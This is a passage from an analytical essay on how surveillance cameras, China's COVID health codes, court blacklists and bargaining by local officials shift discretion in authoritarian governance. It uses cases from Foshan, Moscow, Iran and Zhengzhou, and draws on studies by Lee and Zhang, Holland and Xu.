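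Yu and Creemers also warn that studies of China as an autocracy tend to overestimate how centralised it is. Some of the people shaping its administrative software work for city governments. *The Big Data Bureau* draws on interviews with 14 cadres from data bureaus and planning agencies in four cities. Moving discretion to these officials may not help Beijing much if city leaders decide their promotions. The propaganda department that Pan and Chen studied depended on local leaders in the same way, and it filtered out complaints about those leaders.

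At lower levels of government, much Chinese software collects data and monitors officials without deciding cases. China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024) describes village cadres swamped by apps meant to make their work more efficient. *Technology, institutions, and culture* (Zhan, Ma and Sun, 2025), a case study of a township in Hubei province, found that rigid performance appraisals led to falsified data and attempts to avoid blame. *Dancing with anklets* (Zhou, 2025) found that local officials in a county that was a national pilot for digital villages applied the programme flexibly and experimentally.

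These studies don't follow individual decisions as the Dutch ones do, so they can't show how much discretion has moved to software designers in China. But they suggest that front-line staff keep some control over what they enter. In a chain of linked agencies like the Dutch one, their false entries would also distort decisions by offices that can't check those entries.

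## Buying peace by bending rules, and what enforcement cameras change

Chinese local officials use much of their remaining discretion to stop people from protesting. Stability maintenance is a veto target, meaning that failure on it can cancel out good results elsewhere, so a single protest that blocks a road can ruin an official's record for the year. The quickest way to end such a protest is often to give the protesters some of what they want. The law rarely provides for this, so officials bend rules to do it. When cameras are used to fine every violation, officials have fewer rules they can bend.

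### Bargained authoritarianism

The sociologists Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang called this way of governing bargained authoritarianism. In *The Power of Instability* (2013), they studied how grassroots officials in Beijing and Shenzhen dealt with unrest, and found that the officials absorbed it in three ways. Sometimes they bargained with protesters over cash and concessions. They also drew people into bureaucratic procedures, such as petitions, mediation and lawsuits, which made protesters into applicants with forms and deadlines. And they used patronage, doing small favours for residents who then helped to keep their neighbours calm.

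Lee and Zhang argue that all this takes the politics out of protest, because people who can usually get something from the state have less reason to reject it. The study is an ethnography, so it shows how officials make these deals but not how common they are across China. Beijing and Shenzhen are also rich, and a poor inland county has much less to offer.

### A wage dispute, step by step

This invented case shows what such a deal requires. One morning 300 workers find their toy factory locked and the owner gone. He owes each of them two months' wages at 3,000 yuan a month, or 1.8 million yuan in all. By noon they are sitting on the main road. The lawful remedy is arbitration followed by a court sale of the machines, which could take a year, but the subdistrict official in charge wants the road open by evening.

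She first has to find out whom the workers listen to. They may follow a quiet supervisor who comes from the same village as sixty of them, rather than the man shouting loudest. She also has to guess what they would accept, which is probably less if many have train tickets home for the New Year. It helps that she knows the factory's landlord, who wants his building back and knows roughly what the machines would sell for.

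She offers the workers 70 percent of their wages, 1.26 million yuan, in cash that night. The landlord pays 500,000 in return for the machines, and the subdistrict pays the other 760,000 out of a budget meant for something else. The workers give up the remaining 540,000 and go home.

The deal bends at least three rules. The subdistrict had no duty to pay a private company's wages, the machines should have gone to a court for the benefit of all the creditors, and the police let an illegal roadblock stand all afternoon. Software that applied each rule correctly would have fined the people on the road, registered 300 arbitration claims and frozen the machines, but the workers would still have had no money and no reason to leave.

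But the official's way has drawbacks too. Workers in the factory next door learn that sitting on the road gets people paid, while someone who is owed the same amount and quietly files a claim may wait a year. A common Chinese saying is that a big disturbance gets a big settlement, a small one a small settlement, and no disturbance nothing. The official is also spending public money to protect her own career, so she may well pay more to end a protest than ending it is worth to the state. The deal also does little to prevent a repeat, because the owner has escaped and the next owner can do the same.

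### Forbearance with and without elections

An official with no money to hand out can still let people break a rule. In *Forbearance*, the political scientist Alisha Holland (2016) defines such forbearance as revocable. People who could lose the favour have a reason to stay on good terms with the official.

Holland's *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement*, a study of street vending in three Latin American capitals, reports that vendors in Lima pay about $130 a month in rent after the city evicts them from the pavement. Letting a vendor stay is therefore a favour worth about $1,560 a year to him. Glass of Milk, one of the city's largest social programmes, gives a poor family $115 a year. At Lima's rents, the forty vendors by the bus station would be receiving a benefit worth about $62,000 a year that appears in no budget.

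Holland argues that politicians allow the leniency to win votes. She compared 89 districts in Lima, Santiago and Bogotá, all capitals of democracies. In Lima and Santiago, where each district elects its own mayor, poor districts carried out 78 and 73 percent fewer enforcement operations per vendor than better-off ones, after she controlled for their budgets. In Bogotá, where the citywide mayor appoints the district administrators, enforcement depended on who had elected the mayor, not on a district's poverty. Mayors backed by better-off voters carried out almost five times as many operations as those who represented the poor.

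A Chinese county official is in much the same position as Bogotá's appointed administrators, so under Holland's theory she has no reason to spare the vendors. She might do it out of sympathy or for a bribe, but the motive her superiors give her is fear of a disturbance. This kind of forbearance protects people who could cause trouble, such as the vendors with hot-tempered brothers, but may not protect an old woman who sells socks alone on another street.

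There is less evidence from authoritarian cities. In the best-known case, the state did enforce the rules. *Why all the illegal street vending?* (Holland) points out that the Arab Spring began after a Tunisian vendor set himself on fire in protest against police harassment. Police in many countries harass vendors every day without starting a revolution, so the case is weak evidence of how risky enforcement usually is, but it does show how bad the worst outcome can be for an autocrat. *Enforcement Process Tracing* (Bozçağa and Holland, 2018) treats squatting in Colombian cities and building permits in Turkish ones as examples of the same distributive politics. Turkey is usually classed as a hybrid regime, and its mayors still have to win elections, so votes may explain leniency there too.

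Forbearance also harms some people. According to a study Holland cites, street vendors in Bogotá reduce commercial sales by 14 percent and employment by 16 percent. In her later book, Holland argues that forbearance supports people whom the welfare system has failed but also helps keep that system as it is.

Much of Holland's work tries to distinguish governments that can't enforce a law from those that choose not to. Cameras make the difference much easier to see. An official who relies on foot patrols can always say she has too few inspectors, and nobody in the capital can prove otherwise. Once a camera has recorded every cart, each missing fine is evidence that somebody decided not to issue it. The official then has to enforce the rule or sign an exception, and an exception for forty illegal carts would be hard to explain to an auditor.

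### The fork at Foshan

Chinese drivers experienced camera enforcement before street vendors did. *Traffic police fix fork in Foshan freeway* (Zheng, 2021) reports that electronic monitoring at a fork on an expressway in Foshan, Guangdong province, found 184,373 violations between 18 March 2020 and 1 April 2021, or about 485 a day. Most were illegal lane changes, which usually carry a 200-yuan fine and three points on the driver's licence. If the police had fined every violation at that rate, the fines would have totalled about 37 million yuan.

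Most of the drivers were not being reckless. One complained that the road had no sign directing people to change lanes in advance and no dotted line where cars in the left lanes could lawfully cross. A drone video posted online showed 27 vehicles breaking the rules in three minutes. A police officer standing at the fork would probably have noticed the problem within a morning, and might have waved drivers across or asked for new road markings.

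The police could have seen the problem in their own records, since 485 violations a day at one fork suggest that something is wrong with the road. But the system used each record to support a fine, and the authorities that collected the fines had little reason to look for another use. They changed the road only after complaints spread online and the provincial government sent a task force. The police then announced dotted lines, an alternative lane and clearer signs. According to Global Times' *Traffic police to rectify fines for drivers over improper highway road signs*, they also promised to correct fines caused by the signs.

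Reports differ on the size of the case. According to online rumours, there were more than 624,000 offending drivers and more than 120 million yuan in fines. The police denied both figures, but *Red light for misuse of traffic cameras*, a China Daily editorial published later that year, repeated roughly the same figures as fact. It also put traffic fines collected nationwide in 2020 at about 300 billion yuan and said that some cameras seemed to be there to raise money for local governments.

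China had revised its law on administrative penalties in January 2021, a few months before the Foshan case became public. Article 41, as translated in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), sets conditions for electronic evidence. Before using monitoring equipment, an agency must conduct a legal and a technical review to ensure that the equipment meets the relevant standards and is reasonably placed. The agency must mark the equipment clearly and publish its location. It must also check that the recordings are authentic, clear, complete and accurate, as the law requires.

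Checking the recordings would not have helped in Foshan, because a clear picture of a car crossing a solid line is accurate evidence of a violation. The requirement that cameras be placed reasonably is more useful, but it depends on local authorities that may profit from a badly placed camera. After the law was passed, the Ministry of Public Security issued a notice that cameras must not become "tools for imposing fines". According to Mondaq's *A plausible administrative effort to constrain the discretionary power*, later guidelines from the State Council, China's cabinet, order local governments to find and remove unlawful, unauthorised or unnecessary enforcement cameras, and to report new ones to their superiors every year. They also forbid cameras whose only purpose is to raise more in fines. These further guidelines suggest that the law had not solved the problem.

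The cameras took discretion away from the officer at the roadside, as happened with the Dutch speeding fines, and gave it to whoever decides where the cameras go. That person can still favour some drivers over others, or put a camera at the fork where the road markings are worst.

Vietnam, another one-party state, has begun using AI cameras to enforce traffic rules in its largest cities. Tuoi Tre News' *AI cameras detect over 1,000 traffic violations in Hanoi after 1 week* (2025) reports 1,020 violations in the first week of full operation, including 626 at traffic lights and 361 by riders without helmets. VNA's *HCM City's AI cameras detect 3,400 traffic violations* (2025) reports about 3,400 violations in Ho Chi Minh City in the system's first five or six weeks, with fines of about $75,900. Both cities have millions of motorcyclists, but each recorded far fewer violations a day than the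 single fork in Foshan. Ho Chi Minh City had only 31 AI cameras at intersections, which probably explains much of the difference, and a government with so few cameras still tolerates most of what its drivers do.

### Quarantine fines in Moscow

In the spring of 2020, Moscow's city government made residents who were isolating at home with COVID-19 install an app called Social Monitoring. The app tracked their location and prompted them at unpredictable times to send a photograph of themselves. Residents who missed a request could be fined 4,000 roubles automatically, then about $55. By late May, the city had issued about 54,000 fines, according to city officials.

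The city treated a missing photograph as evidence that a patient had gone out, although patients could also miss a request because they were asleep with a fever or the app had crashed. Human Rights Watch criticised the system that May for fining people who had not left home, including some who had missed a request in the middle of the night. Some patients surely did go out, so the total number of fines doesn't show how many were wrong. A police officer who rang the bell and found a sick woman in bed would not have fined her for being slow to answer the door. The app had no way to make that allowance, and a patient who could not leave her flat was badly placed to contest the fine.

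### Iran's dress-code cameras

Unlike the Foshan drivers and the Moscow patients, who mostly had no objection to the rules themselves, many Iranian women object to the law that makes them cover their hair, and they break it openly. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras in the streets to detect unveiled women. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify these women and warn them by text message, and threatened to impound cars whose drivers or passengers were unveiled.

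A police officer on an Iranian street can look away from a woman without a headscarf, and his superiors never have to decide whether he should. A camera records her violation, so someone in authority has to decide what to do about it. If there are too many women to punish, the leaders have to choose between mass punishment and a visible retreat. In December 2024 they retreated, at least partly, by holding back a law parliament had passed with much heavier penalties for breaking the dress code, just before it was due to take effect.

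The cameras did not restore obedience to the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women were still defying it in public before January 2026, when the largest protests since 1979 spread to all 31 provinces. The government survived by force, with its troops and foreign militias firing live ammunition, and more than 30,000 people may have died.

Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the uprising as evidence of the limits of AI, but this part of their argument is rather weak, because a system for detecting bare heads was never likely to stop millions of people from marching. The women's continued defiance is better evidence. It suggests that automatic detection adds little when a very large number of people break a rule together and the state is unwilling to punish most of them. Detection was already easy, since any passer-by could see that a woman's hair was uncovered.

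### Whether surveillance replaces concessions

Lee and Zhang described China before the largest expansion of its surveillance. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen consider growing suppression and mass surveillance the most significant change in Chinese politics and society between late 2012 and 2020. If the state can now find likely organisers in advance, it may no longer need to pay for peace.

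Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance gives a dictator reason to arrest more people and spend less on benefits. The dictator faces a few radicals, who would organise a protest, and many moderates, who might join one. Because people hide their opinions, he can't tell the two groups apart, so he spends money on benefits for everyone. The benefits are enough to keep the moderates at home, and without them the radicals can't do much. If surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them instead, which is cheaper.

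Xu tests the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China built in phases. The first phase, finished in 2005, linked databases of residents to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. Some of the people it tracks are petitioners, who take complaints to higher levels of government. A subdistrict official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop her. Her main bargaining power was the threat to make that journey, so a county that can stop her at the station has much less reason to offer her a settlement.

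Xu measured the effect on budgets by comparing places that finished the first phase earlier with those that finished later. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing the phase, and Xu treated the other 280 or so as not yet finished. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in spending between the two groups over the same years. It assumes that spending in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The data cover about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007.

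Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 percent more in counties with the finished system. A second model, which allows for the possibility that past spending influenced where the system came first, gives 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two numbers as upper and lower bounds. A further estimate, in yuan, compares several parts of the budget:

| Spending per county | Change relative to counties without the finished system |
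|---|---|
| Police, prosecutors and courts | +28.8 million yuan |
| Welfare | −30.7 million yuan |
| Agriculture | −9.9 million yuan |
| Education | −4.3 million yuan (not statistically significant) |

The negative figures mean that spending grew more slowly than elsewhere, not that counties cut it. The combined shortfall in welfare, agriculture and education is about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so the counties weren't simply moving money from those areas to security.

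The second phase added street cameras, which about 660 counties and urban districts piloted in three waves, completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared these places with others using a list of political prisoners kept by a commission of the United States Congress, which had 4,531 usable entries for 2006 to 2017. The average county had 0.13 new political prisoners a year. The cameras added about 0.1, which nearly doubles the rate but amounts to one more political prisoner a year for every ten counties. The effect remains when Xu leaves out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, although it is then only 0.04 in one of the two models.

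The evidence that surveillance increased repression is fairly good. Trends in the two groups were similar before the systems arrived, and earlier arrests did not predict which counties became pilots. The evidence on concessions is weaker. The budget data include only two years after the first phase, and the prefectures that won awards may have had ambitious police chiefs who would have got more money anyway. For the camera phase, Xu had to measure concessions by outcomes such as hospital beds and harvests. Pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds and 4.7 percent less grain than expected, but Xu found no clear effect on welfare centres or the number of schoolchildren. Xu argues that city cameras could hardly affect farming except through the government's choices, but the lower grain output could also mean that pilot counties were losing farmland to construction faster than the others.

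Xu's measures also don't include the kind of deal that Lee and Zhang studied. Pensions and hospital beds go to everyone who qualifies, while the toy factory's workers got a payment that nobody else could claim. Xu expects dictators to avoid individual payments, partly because they encourage others to protest and partly because either side can break its promise later. But Xu concedes that surveillance might help a government target benefits at individuals, and that the data can't rule this out. A county could therefore have spent less on welfare, arrested more activists and bargained just as much as before.

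In the toy factory case, the police might have learned about the quiet supervisor by monitoring the messages workers exchanged the night before. They could have detained him at dawn, and without him the other 299 might never have reached the road. The state would have saved 760,000 yuan. This is the strongest reply to the claim that a ruler needs officials who can bargain, because the software only has to identify the person who could organise the others, not understand the dispute. Surveillance works less well against trouble that has no organiser, such as a fight that starts when an inspector grabs a cart.

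Surveillance may also stop producing more arrests after a while. The difference in political prisoners between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide, but the data don't show which. If people were hiding, the cameras were becoming less useful. But the police may need fewer arrests if surveillance discourages people from acting. Xu's later research, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), found that surveillance does reduce political participation, and that it can spread without much resistance because it is unintrusive.

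Cameras that issue fines lack this advantage because they fine everyone they catch. The Foshan drivers had probably passed hundreds of police cameras without complaint before one started fining them 200 yuan each time. An autocrat who wants to avoid unrest might therefore do best to use cameras to monitor street vendors but let county officials decide whether to fine them.

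## China's COVID-19 health codes

Between February 2020 and December 2022, Chinese cities used software to decide whether people could board a train, enter a shop or leave home. The software gave each resident a health code, a QR code on their phone coloured green, yellow or red. It took many decisions away from guards and neighbourhood workers, but some officials could still change a code's colour by hand.

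### How a person got a colour

Local governments had begun with cruder measures, such as cutting off transport and sealing housing estates. *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* (Cong, 2021) describes villagers digging up roads to keep outsiders away, and districts expelling people who had come from Hubei, the province where the outbreak began. On 6 February 2020 the city of Hangzhou asked the technology company Alibaba for a program that would let employees return to work, and the health code went live within four days. Tencent launched its own in Shenzhen around the same time, and most other cities soon followed.

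Users filled in a form with their name, identity number, symptoms, recent travel and contact with infected people. The software combined their answers with data from hospitals, transport operators and mobile networks, which record roughly where each phone has been. From 2021 it also retrieved test results and vaccination records automatically, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022). Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, describes how people entering an office or supermarket either showed their code to an inspector or first scanned a barcode at the entrance, called a venue code, which recorded the visit and returned their current colour.

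The rules varied from place to place. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市新冠肺炎疫情防控健康码管理与服务暂行办法* (2021) sets out one city's version:

| Colour | Who received it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Confirmed and suspected cases, their close contacts and those people's contacts, and anyone needing isolation "for other reasons" | No going out |
| Yellow | People with symptoms and possible exposure, arrivals from risk areas, people exposed to an infected person or contaminated place, and anyone an on-site investigation judged a risk | Restricted movement; whoever noticed the code had to hold the person there and tell the neighbourhood |
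| Green | Everyone else | Free movement |

The red and yellow lists both end with a clause that let officials add almost anyone. Other cities used the colours differently. By September 2022, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022) listed people who skipped the city's mass testing among those whose codes would turn yellow, so a yellow code there could mean disobedience as well as risk.

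Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* explains that local governments could alter the rules and add their own data. Suzhou's government had engineers change the software so that it could mark the city's 8 million migrants as provisionally safe and withdraw that status later. Many places didn't recognise each other's codes, and people complained of "one person, six codes". The central government published national standards in April 2020, but *China's Health Code* (Zhao 2022) reports that provinces continued to share as little data with it as they could. So although the system looked from outside like a success for central control, Beijing had a limited view of how local officials were using it.

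### A lawyer with a red code

On 14 February 2020 Matt Ma, a 36-year-old lawyer, was in his ancestral hometown of Lishui and needed a code to return to Hangzhou, where he lived. He filled in a form and got a red code, although he had not been near Hubei. He rang a government helpline but got only an automated reply. His code later turned green without explanation. Journalist Viola Zhou's *How big data is dividing the public in China’s coronavirus fight* quotes him as saying, "I felt I was at the mercy of big data."

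Another man did reach someone who could help, but only after officials had pulled him off a plane in Harbin on 12 February. He had shared a flight with a coronavirus patient four weeks earlier, on 15 January, and had never fallen ill. A red code required two weeks of quarantine. Police changed the colour of his code by hand two days after he was taken off the plane.

By 17 February about 335,000 of the 7.6 million people registered in Hangzhou had red codes. The city had reported only 113 cases early that month, so nearly all of those people must have been uninfected. Quarantine is meant to hold people who might be infected until they know, so a red code for an uninfected person was not necessarily a mistake. But this made real mistakes hard to prove. As Cong points out, the code estimated risk rather than detecting contact, so a person who stayed healthy for 14 days had not shown that the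 estimate was wrong. For the 93 percent with green codes, the system was much less rigid than keeping everyone at home.

The health code form gave people a reason to lie. Some users said their codes turned red after they reported a stuffy nose or fatigue, and one group of red-code holders discussed borrowing other people's identity cards and accounts to get past checkpoints. A doctor can ask a follow-up question about a stuffy nose, but the form only recorded the answer. Anyone who had learned that a truthful answer could turn their code red would probably leave the box empty next time.

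Appeals improved later. In March 2022, many people's codes in Fujian province turned red or yellow because they had once lived in a risk area or were registered there, despite not having visited it for 14 days. The province had deliberately assigned codes first and removed the wrong ones afterwards. A father's code could also turn yellow because his son used a SIM card registered in his father's name. According to *健康码突然变为红/黄码，该怎么办？* (Zhang, 2022), the province increased its helpline staff to 200 and told people to contact their neighbourhood office.

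Neighbourhood workers then checked where the person had been. For wrong yellow codes, the local epidemic office sent the province a stamped list of the confirmed errors (Fujian Health News, 2022). The province thus relied on local knowledge again, but only to correct its database. A worker who knew that a neighbour had not left the street for a month couldn't turn his code green herself. He could often clear a yellow code faster by taking two tests within three days, which didn't require anyone to decide whether the code had been wrong.

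### What the software got wrong and what people got wrong

The code failed people who had no suitable phone. Liu notes that 897 million people in China had phones with internet access in 2019, out of a population of 1.4 billion. Some of the other 500 million were small children, but many were old or poor. Chongqing let people without a suitable phone have an adult relative who lived with them apply on their behalf, and it asked places "with the conditions" to open a separate lane for people without codes. Old people who had no phone and lived alone therefore had to rely on their district to open such a lane.

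A health code crash can stop a whole city, whereas a guard's faulty thermometer delays only one queue. Hangzhou's code crashed on 6 May 2020. Xi'an's crashed on 20 December 2021 and again on 4 January 2022, during a lockdown in which the city was repeatedly testing its residents. The city then suspended the head of its big data bureau.

But people were responsible for some of the worst cases of rigidity. On 1 January 2022, staff at a hospital in Xi'an kept a woman who was eight months pregnant waiting outside for about two hours because her negative test had expired a few hours earlier. She lost the baby. No software physically stopped the staff from letting her in. Rules issued in Chongqing two months earlier required hospitals to treat even yellow-code emergency patients, using the same precautions as for a suspected case.

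Local cadres also imposed restrictions that no code required. In January 2022 the head of Dancheng county in Henan threatened to quarantine and then detain people who "maliciously" came home for the New Year from risk areas. That June, according to China Daily's *Abuse of epidemic controls criticized* (2022), the central government had to tell local authorities not to impose excessive limits on travellers from low-risk regions. Neighbourhood grid workers sometimes forced their way into homes, although Thornton notes that they had no legal power to do so.

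Officials had a career incentive to be too strict. Let *p* be the chance that someone is infected, *m* the damage to an official's career if he misses a real case, and *c* the damage if he confines a healthy person. He best protects his career by confining everyone whose *p* is above *c*/(*c* + *m*). If a missed case would hurt him 10,000 times as much as a needless quarantine, he confines anyone with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being infected. He would choose the same cut-off whether he was writing rules for software or giving orders to a guard.

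Beijing set the penalties for local authorities, which Thornton describes as facing sanctions if they seemed to be "lying flat", meaning not trying hard enough. The pressure grew when the more infectious Omicron variant arrived. Discretion did little to soften the rule here because the officials who had it feared their superiors more than the people they confined.

### The Zhengzhou depositors

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings online, saying they were upgrading their systems. Depositors soon found they couldn't withdraw cash at the counter either. In late May, some of them protested outside the banking regulator in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and more planned to come in June.

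One depositor tested negative and checked that her code was green before setting out. It turned red when she scanned the venue code at Zhengzhou station, and officials told her to go straight home or spend 14 days in isolation. Wang (2022) collects several such accounts from the Chinese press in *健康码“赋色权”绝不能滥用*. The reason shown on screen, that the depositors had arrived from abroad, was false, and travelling companions without accounts at the banks kept their green codes. A depositor in Beijing turned red without leaving the city, after scanning a photograph of the station's code posted in a chat group.

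At first no agency would admit to turning the depositors' health codes red. According to reporting summarised in ChinAI's *The Abuse of Red Health Codes*, the provincial health commission blamed the province's big data office when reporters called, and the big data office said that local offices assigned the codes. After national press coverage on 14 June, depositors' codes began turning green again.

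Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities announced their findings on 22 June. The officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had come to Henan and scanned venue codes there, while the other 871 were not in the province. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists the five people responsible:

| Person | Position | Part in the affair | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
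| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the city's epidemic command centre | Made the decision | Dismissed from party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy there, and head of the city's Communist Youth League | Made the decision with Feng | Serious party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | Official working on social stability and health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
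| Zhao Yong | Official working on social stability and health codes | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of a city big data company | Carried it out | Demerit |

Feng was also executive deputy head of the party commission that oversees the city's police and courts, a job that included preventing protests. The announcement did not explain how his group had obtained the banks' customer details. A lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* pointed out that the punishments were internal to the party and did not settle legal liability.

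Depositors' codes turned red again about two weeks later. Around 400 depositors were planning to gather in Zhengzhou on Friday 8 July, one of them told Sixth Tone (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022). That morning, nine depositors in different provinces found that their codes were red. Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong, rang Zhengzhou's city hotline, and her code turned green within minutes. The city's big data bureau blamed technical problems during an upgrade the night before.

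The upgrade might have restored the June list by accident, though that would mean someone had kept the list. People who weren't depositors may also have had the same trouble without telling a reporter. Two days later, several thousand depositors protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch anyway, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them. The next day, the authorities announced they would start repaying smaller depositors.

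The station guard had almost no discretion. He could see a healthy traveller with a recent negative test, but his scanner showed red. Discretion had passed to whoever could edit the database. Bovens and Zouridis expected it to pass to software designers, but Feng needed only a list of names and three subordinates willing to enter it. Without the health code, he would have had to send police after hundreds of people across several provinces, and far more officials would have had a chance to refuse or to warn somebody.

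Officials also need very little local knowledge to use this kind of discretion. An official who settles a factory protest has to learn who the workers trust and what they would accept, but Feng's group could stop people while knowing nothing about them except where they banked. Treating them all alike helped to expose the group, because hundreds of depositors could compare screens and find the same false reason. If the group had given red codes to only a few dozen likely organisers, with a more plausible excuse, Beijing might never have heard about it.

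### Why the restrictions ended so suddenly

Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the health code as their main example of what they call "threshold whiplash". In their account, a state that uses a rigid cut-off to catch every threat also catches many harmless people, who grow angry until the state abruptly loosens its controls. After years of wrong codes and strict lockdowns, protests broke out in several Chinese cities in November 2022. The protests were the largest since 1989, according to Chen (2024). On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions.

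The code must have added to the anger, and the Zhengzhou case showed the whole country that officials could misuse it. But the cut-off was not very rigid. Cities often changed their colour rules, and a close contact in Chongqing was red by definition, not because a model had given him a high score. The goal of stopping every outbreak hardly changed. That October, a protester hung a banner on a Beijing bridge demanding food instead of tests and freedom instead of lockdowns. A fire that killed ten people in Urumqi, a city that had been under lockdown for months, set off the November protests.

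Omicron also caused too many cases for the policy to work, however the colours were adjusted. Suppose each case has 20 close contacts, and each of those has 10 contacts of their own. A rule that gives all of them red codes confines 220 people per case. With 40 new cases a day, it adds 8,800 red codes a day, which a country of 1.4 billion can manage. In late November 2022 China was reporting about 40,000 new cases a day, so the same rule would add 8.8 million. The government had stopped tracing contacts of contacts on 11 November, two weeks before the protests spread, which would cut the figure in this example to 800,000.

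That timing suggests that the leadership was already retreating before the protests and that the protests sped up the retreat. The leadership also had economic reasons to retreat, since growth in 2022 was about 3 percent against a target of around 5.5 percent. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention the economic strain and official statements that the virus had weakened, but they don't try to separate these causes from the effect of the code. Their word "cycles" is also hard to justify from a single ending.

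*Data Governance in Public Health Crisis* (2026), a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, partly supports their argument. It concludes that the code worked efficiently at first and later became disordered, and that the disorder led to the protests that ended the policy. But it attributes the disorder to campaign-style government as well as to technology that no longer suited the conditions. The thesis also compares two cities that ran their codes on shared data with a poorer county that relied mainly on manual control. The county's system gradually stopped working too, although it should have coped better with changing conditions if digital rigidity had been the main problem.

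## China's credit blacklists

Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published a national list of "judgment defaulters", people and companies that refuse to obey court judgments. A Chinese court can keep a debtor off planes and the fastest trains for years, whereas a red health code usually confined someone for a couple of weeks. Courts rely on airlines, railways and banks to enforce the ban. Many government agencies keep blacklists of their own.

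### No national score

China has no system that gives every citizen a score for good behaviour, although foreign politicians and commentators often describe these lists as part of one. Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who has translated many of the official documents, explained this in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System* (2018). Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls the idea "more bogeyman than reality".

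China's social credit system is a collection of records about whether companies and people have followed the law. The Berlin think tank MERICS says in *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* that the system's main purpose has become enforcing existing laws and regulations. In *China’s social credit system is actually quite boring*, Brussee describes it as fragmented, local and aimed mostly at businesses. The legal scholar Rogier Creemers calls it fairly low-tech.

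The myth has some basis, because a few local governments did give residents points. Suining county in Jiangsu province tried this in 2010, and state newspapers criticised it harshly. MERICS reports that later points schemes ended or became voluntary.

Tax offices, market regulators and other agencies keep blacklists for their own sectors. The financial regulator began one on 1 October 2026. Economic Information Daily's *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台* (2026) lists three grounds for inclusion: obtaining loans by fraud, obtaining a licence by deception or bribery, and losing a business licence as a punishment. Flight bans are almost unique to the courts' list, according to an essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog.

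### From a court order to a refused ticket

Suppose a woman closes her restaurant owing her landlord 80,000 yuan.

1. The landlord sues and wins. She doesn't pay by the deadline, so he asks the court to enforce the judgment.
2. The court looks for her assets and can issue a spending restriction order. This bars her from flights, soft-sleeper berths, holidays and every seat on G-class trains, the fastest kind. She can still travel second class on slower high-speed trains.
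3. If the court decides that she could pay but refuses, it also adds her to the defaulter list and publishes her name and part of her identity card number.
4. The court shares the entry with banks, transport companies and other agencies.
5. She tries to book a flight. Travellers in China buy tickets with their identity numbers, so the booking system finds a match and rejects her. A bank that checks the list may refuse her a loan.
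6. She pays the landlord. The court then has three working days to delete the entry, and everyone who copied it has to update their records too.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate measures that people often confuse. A debtor who has nothing should stay off the defaulter list but can still face the spending restriction. *“花式”逃债终落空* (People's Court Daily, 2026) describes a case in Huzhou in which the court found no assets and suspended enforcement, but the debtor still could not lawfully fly. He flew anyway, and had received more than 290,000 yuan without declaring it, so the court sent him to prison for 18 months. The restriction was easy to justify in his case, but a debtor who really had no money would have faced the same one.

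### How many people courts list and remove

Courts made 2.34 million new listings in 2025, about 117,000 fewer than the year before, and removed 2.67 million through credit repair, the official term for clearing a bad record. These figures, from ET Net's *最高法：2025年新納入失信名單233.98萬人次，連續兩年下降*, count listings, so someone with three unpaid judgments may appear three times. New listings first fell in 2024, and by the end of 2025 removals had exceeded new listings for seven quarters in a row.

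Enforcement cases rose by about 15 percent in 2025 while new listings fell by about 5 percent, so courts made roughly a sixth fewer listings per case. Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official, attributed the fall to more precise punishment and stricter control over who goes on the list. He may well be right, but local courts also had a reason to keep the number low once the leadership had praised the drop. The totals don't show whether the courts were sparing the right people.

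The court also claims that pressure from the list has made 18.65 million debtors pay. Some of them would surely have paid anyway.

### How wrong entries arise

A blacklist entry can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong when the debtor pays and nobody deletes it. The lawyer Li Xiaolin learned he was on a blacklist when he tried to fly home from a work trip in 2016, according to WSJ's *China's Chilling Social Credit Blacklist* (2017). The booking system rejected his identity card because a court had listed him for failing to carry out an order the year before, a matter he thought he had resolved. He was stranded more than 1,200 miles from home.

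Companies have similar trouble. Gao Xiaoli, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, said in a March 2026 interview that poor transmission of litigation data could cause firms to be "over-flagged" for ordinary lawsuits. She also said that courts needed to update their records promptly so that old information did not stop firms from borrowing.

Courts can also list people who are unable to pay, although the defaulter list is meant for those who can pay but won't. Telling the two apart takes some local knowledge. If the restaurant owner's bank account is empty, she might be broke, or she might have moved her money into her brother's account. A neighbour might know which, but a judge has little time to ask. Courts closed 10.5 million enforcement cases in 2025. According to Huanqiu's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人*, the Supreme People's Court admitted that irregular enforcement occurred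 under this pressure and was quite serious in some places.

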